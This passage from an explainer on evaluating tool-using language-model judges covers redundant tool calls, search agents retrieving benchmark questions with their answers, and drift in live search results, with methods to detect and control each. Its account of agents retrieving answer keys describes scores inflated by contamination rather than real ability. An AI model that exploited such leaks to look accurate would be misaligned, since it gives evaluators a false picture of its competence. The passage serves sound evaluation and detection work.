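Sonnet 5's perfect scores exclude the cases it refused. Even so, the recent backbones' results are impressive and suggest that the errors of older judges needn't be permanent. But the task is about as favourable to tools as possible, since they can measure every requirement. Alpman and colleagues also didn't test the judges without tools or with a simpler prompt, so we can't tell how much the copying helped.

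The same study tested agents that designed antibodies instead of judging them. With tools, the share of designs that met all the requirements rose by about 30 percentage points, but the share that beat the starting antibody's predicted binding strength fell by 4.2 points. A judge could similarly give too much weight to whatever its tools can measure.

### Surplus calls

Alpman and colleagues also used the programs to find the minimum number of tool calls for each task. They counted each judge's extra calls and sorted them by type. Some repeated a call whose result the judge already had, some handled sequences one at a time when a single call could have covered them all, and others used a tool the task didn't require. Most judges made few extra calls on average, and the main type varied by model.

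Five of the six judges agreed with the programs on every case they marked, so their extra tool calls added time and expense without reducing accuracy. The tools in this study return the same value every time, but an extra web search can bring in new, irrelevant text, which may be why TALE got worse in its fourth round.

The software can store each result and return it when the judge repeats a call, which removes most of the overhead. If the judge makes a separate call for each item, an instruction to combine the calls may be enough, and Alpman and colleagues' prompt includes one. If the judge calls the wrong tool, the fix is more likely to be clearer tool descriptions.

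Most judging tasks have no program to set the minimum. A developer can instead delete one tool result from a saved trace and have the judge decide again. If removing a certain tool's results rarely changes the verdict, that tool isn't contributing much.

### Searches that find the answer key

Some errors stay hidden because the search engine finds the test itself. The judge then looks accurate on the benchmark and does worse on new work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this in agents that answer medical questions. They separate three kinds of leak and look for each one differently:

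| Leak | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| The search returns addresses linked to the benchmark | Match the addresses against known dataset sites, exam sites and benchmark names |
| A page contains the question or its source, without the answer | Find the longest passage that the page shares with the question, and divide its length by the question's |
| A page contains both the question and the answer | Have a language model check the page for direct evidence of the answer |

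Comparing the last method with human labels on one benchmark, they found that it caught 83.3% of these leaks with no false alarms.

How often answers leaked varied widely. Tongyi Deep Research, an open research agent, retrieved the answer along with the question for 507 of 2,089 questions from MedMCQA, an older benchmark that many websites have copied. It did so for only 23 of 2,450 questions from the harder MedXpertQA. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%.

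That estimate is rough because they compared questions that had leaks with questions that didn't and assumed the two groups were equally difficult. On MedQA, Tongyi scored 88.0% when its searches returned benchmark-related addresses and 92.8% when they didn't. Harder questions probably led to more searching and therefore more chances of a leak. Rerunning the same questions with the leaked pages blocked would be a fairer test.

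A judge that searches the web could find the same pages, but its text-only control couldn't. Suppose a judge agrees with the labels on 820 of 1,000 pairs with search and 760 without. With search, it finds the answer key for 80 pairs and gets them all right. When those pages are blocked, it gets only 50 of the 80 right, so its total falls to 790 and the gain from search drops from 6 percentage points to 3.

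Exam-preparation sites and forums also carry many of the questions, so blocking one dataset site isn't enough. Wang and colleagues recommend running agents in an isolated environment that keeps out benchmark material, publishing the full search record, and using private or newly written questions. A page that contains the right answer isn't necessarily a leak. A judge checking a drug dose should be able to find the correct dose, but not the test question with its answer marked.

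### Search results that change

When two runs of a judge with live search disagree, the cause may be random sampling by the model or a change in the search results. To separate these causes, a developer can save the search results and run the judge several times on them, then run it the same number of times with live search. If 4% of verdicts change between runs on the saved results and 9% change with live search, changes in the search results account for about 5 percentage points.

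The simplest way to freeze the results is to store what each query returned and replay it, but a judge that words a query differently will get nothing. This would favour the judge whose queries were recorded. For comparisons between judges, a saved collection of pages with its own search engine is better, because every judge can send its own queries. The collection should include pages from several judges' searches, as well as some irrelevant ones, or finding the evidence becomes too easy.

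Freezing doesn't remove leaks, so the developer has to filter the pages before saving them. The reference labels should also date from about the same time as the pages. If someone breaks a record in June, a judge that reads pages from May will name the previous holder, and that answer will count as an error against a label from July.
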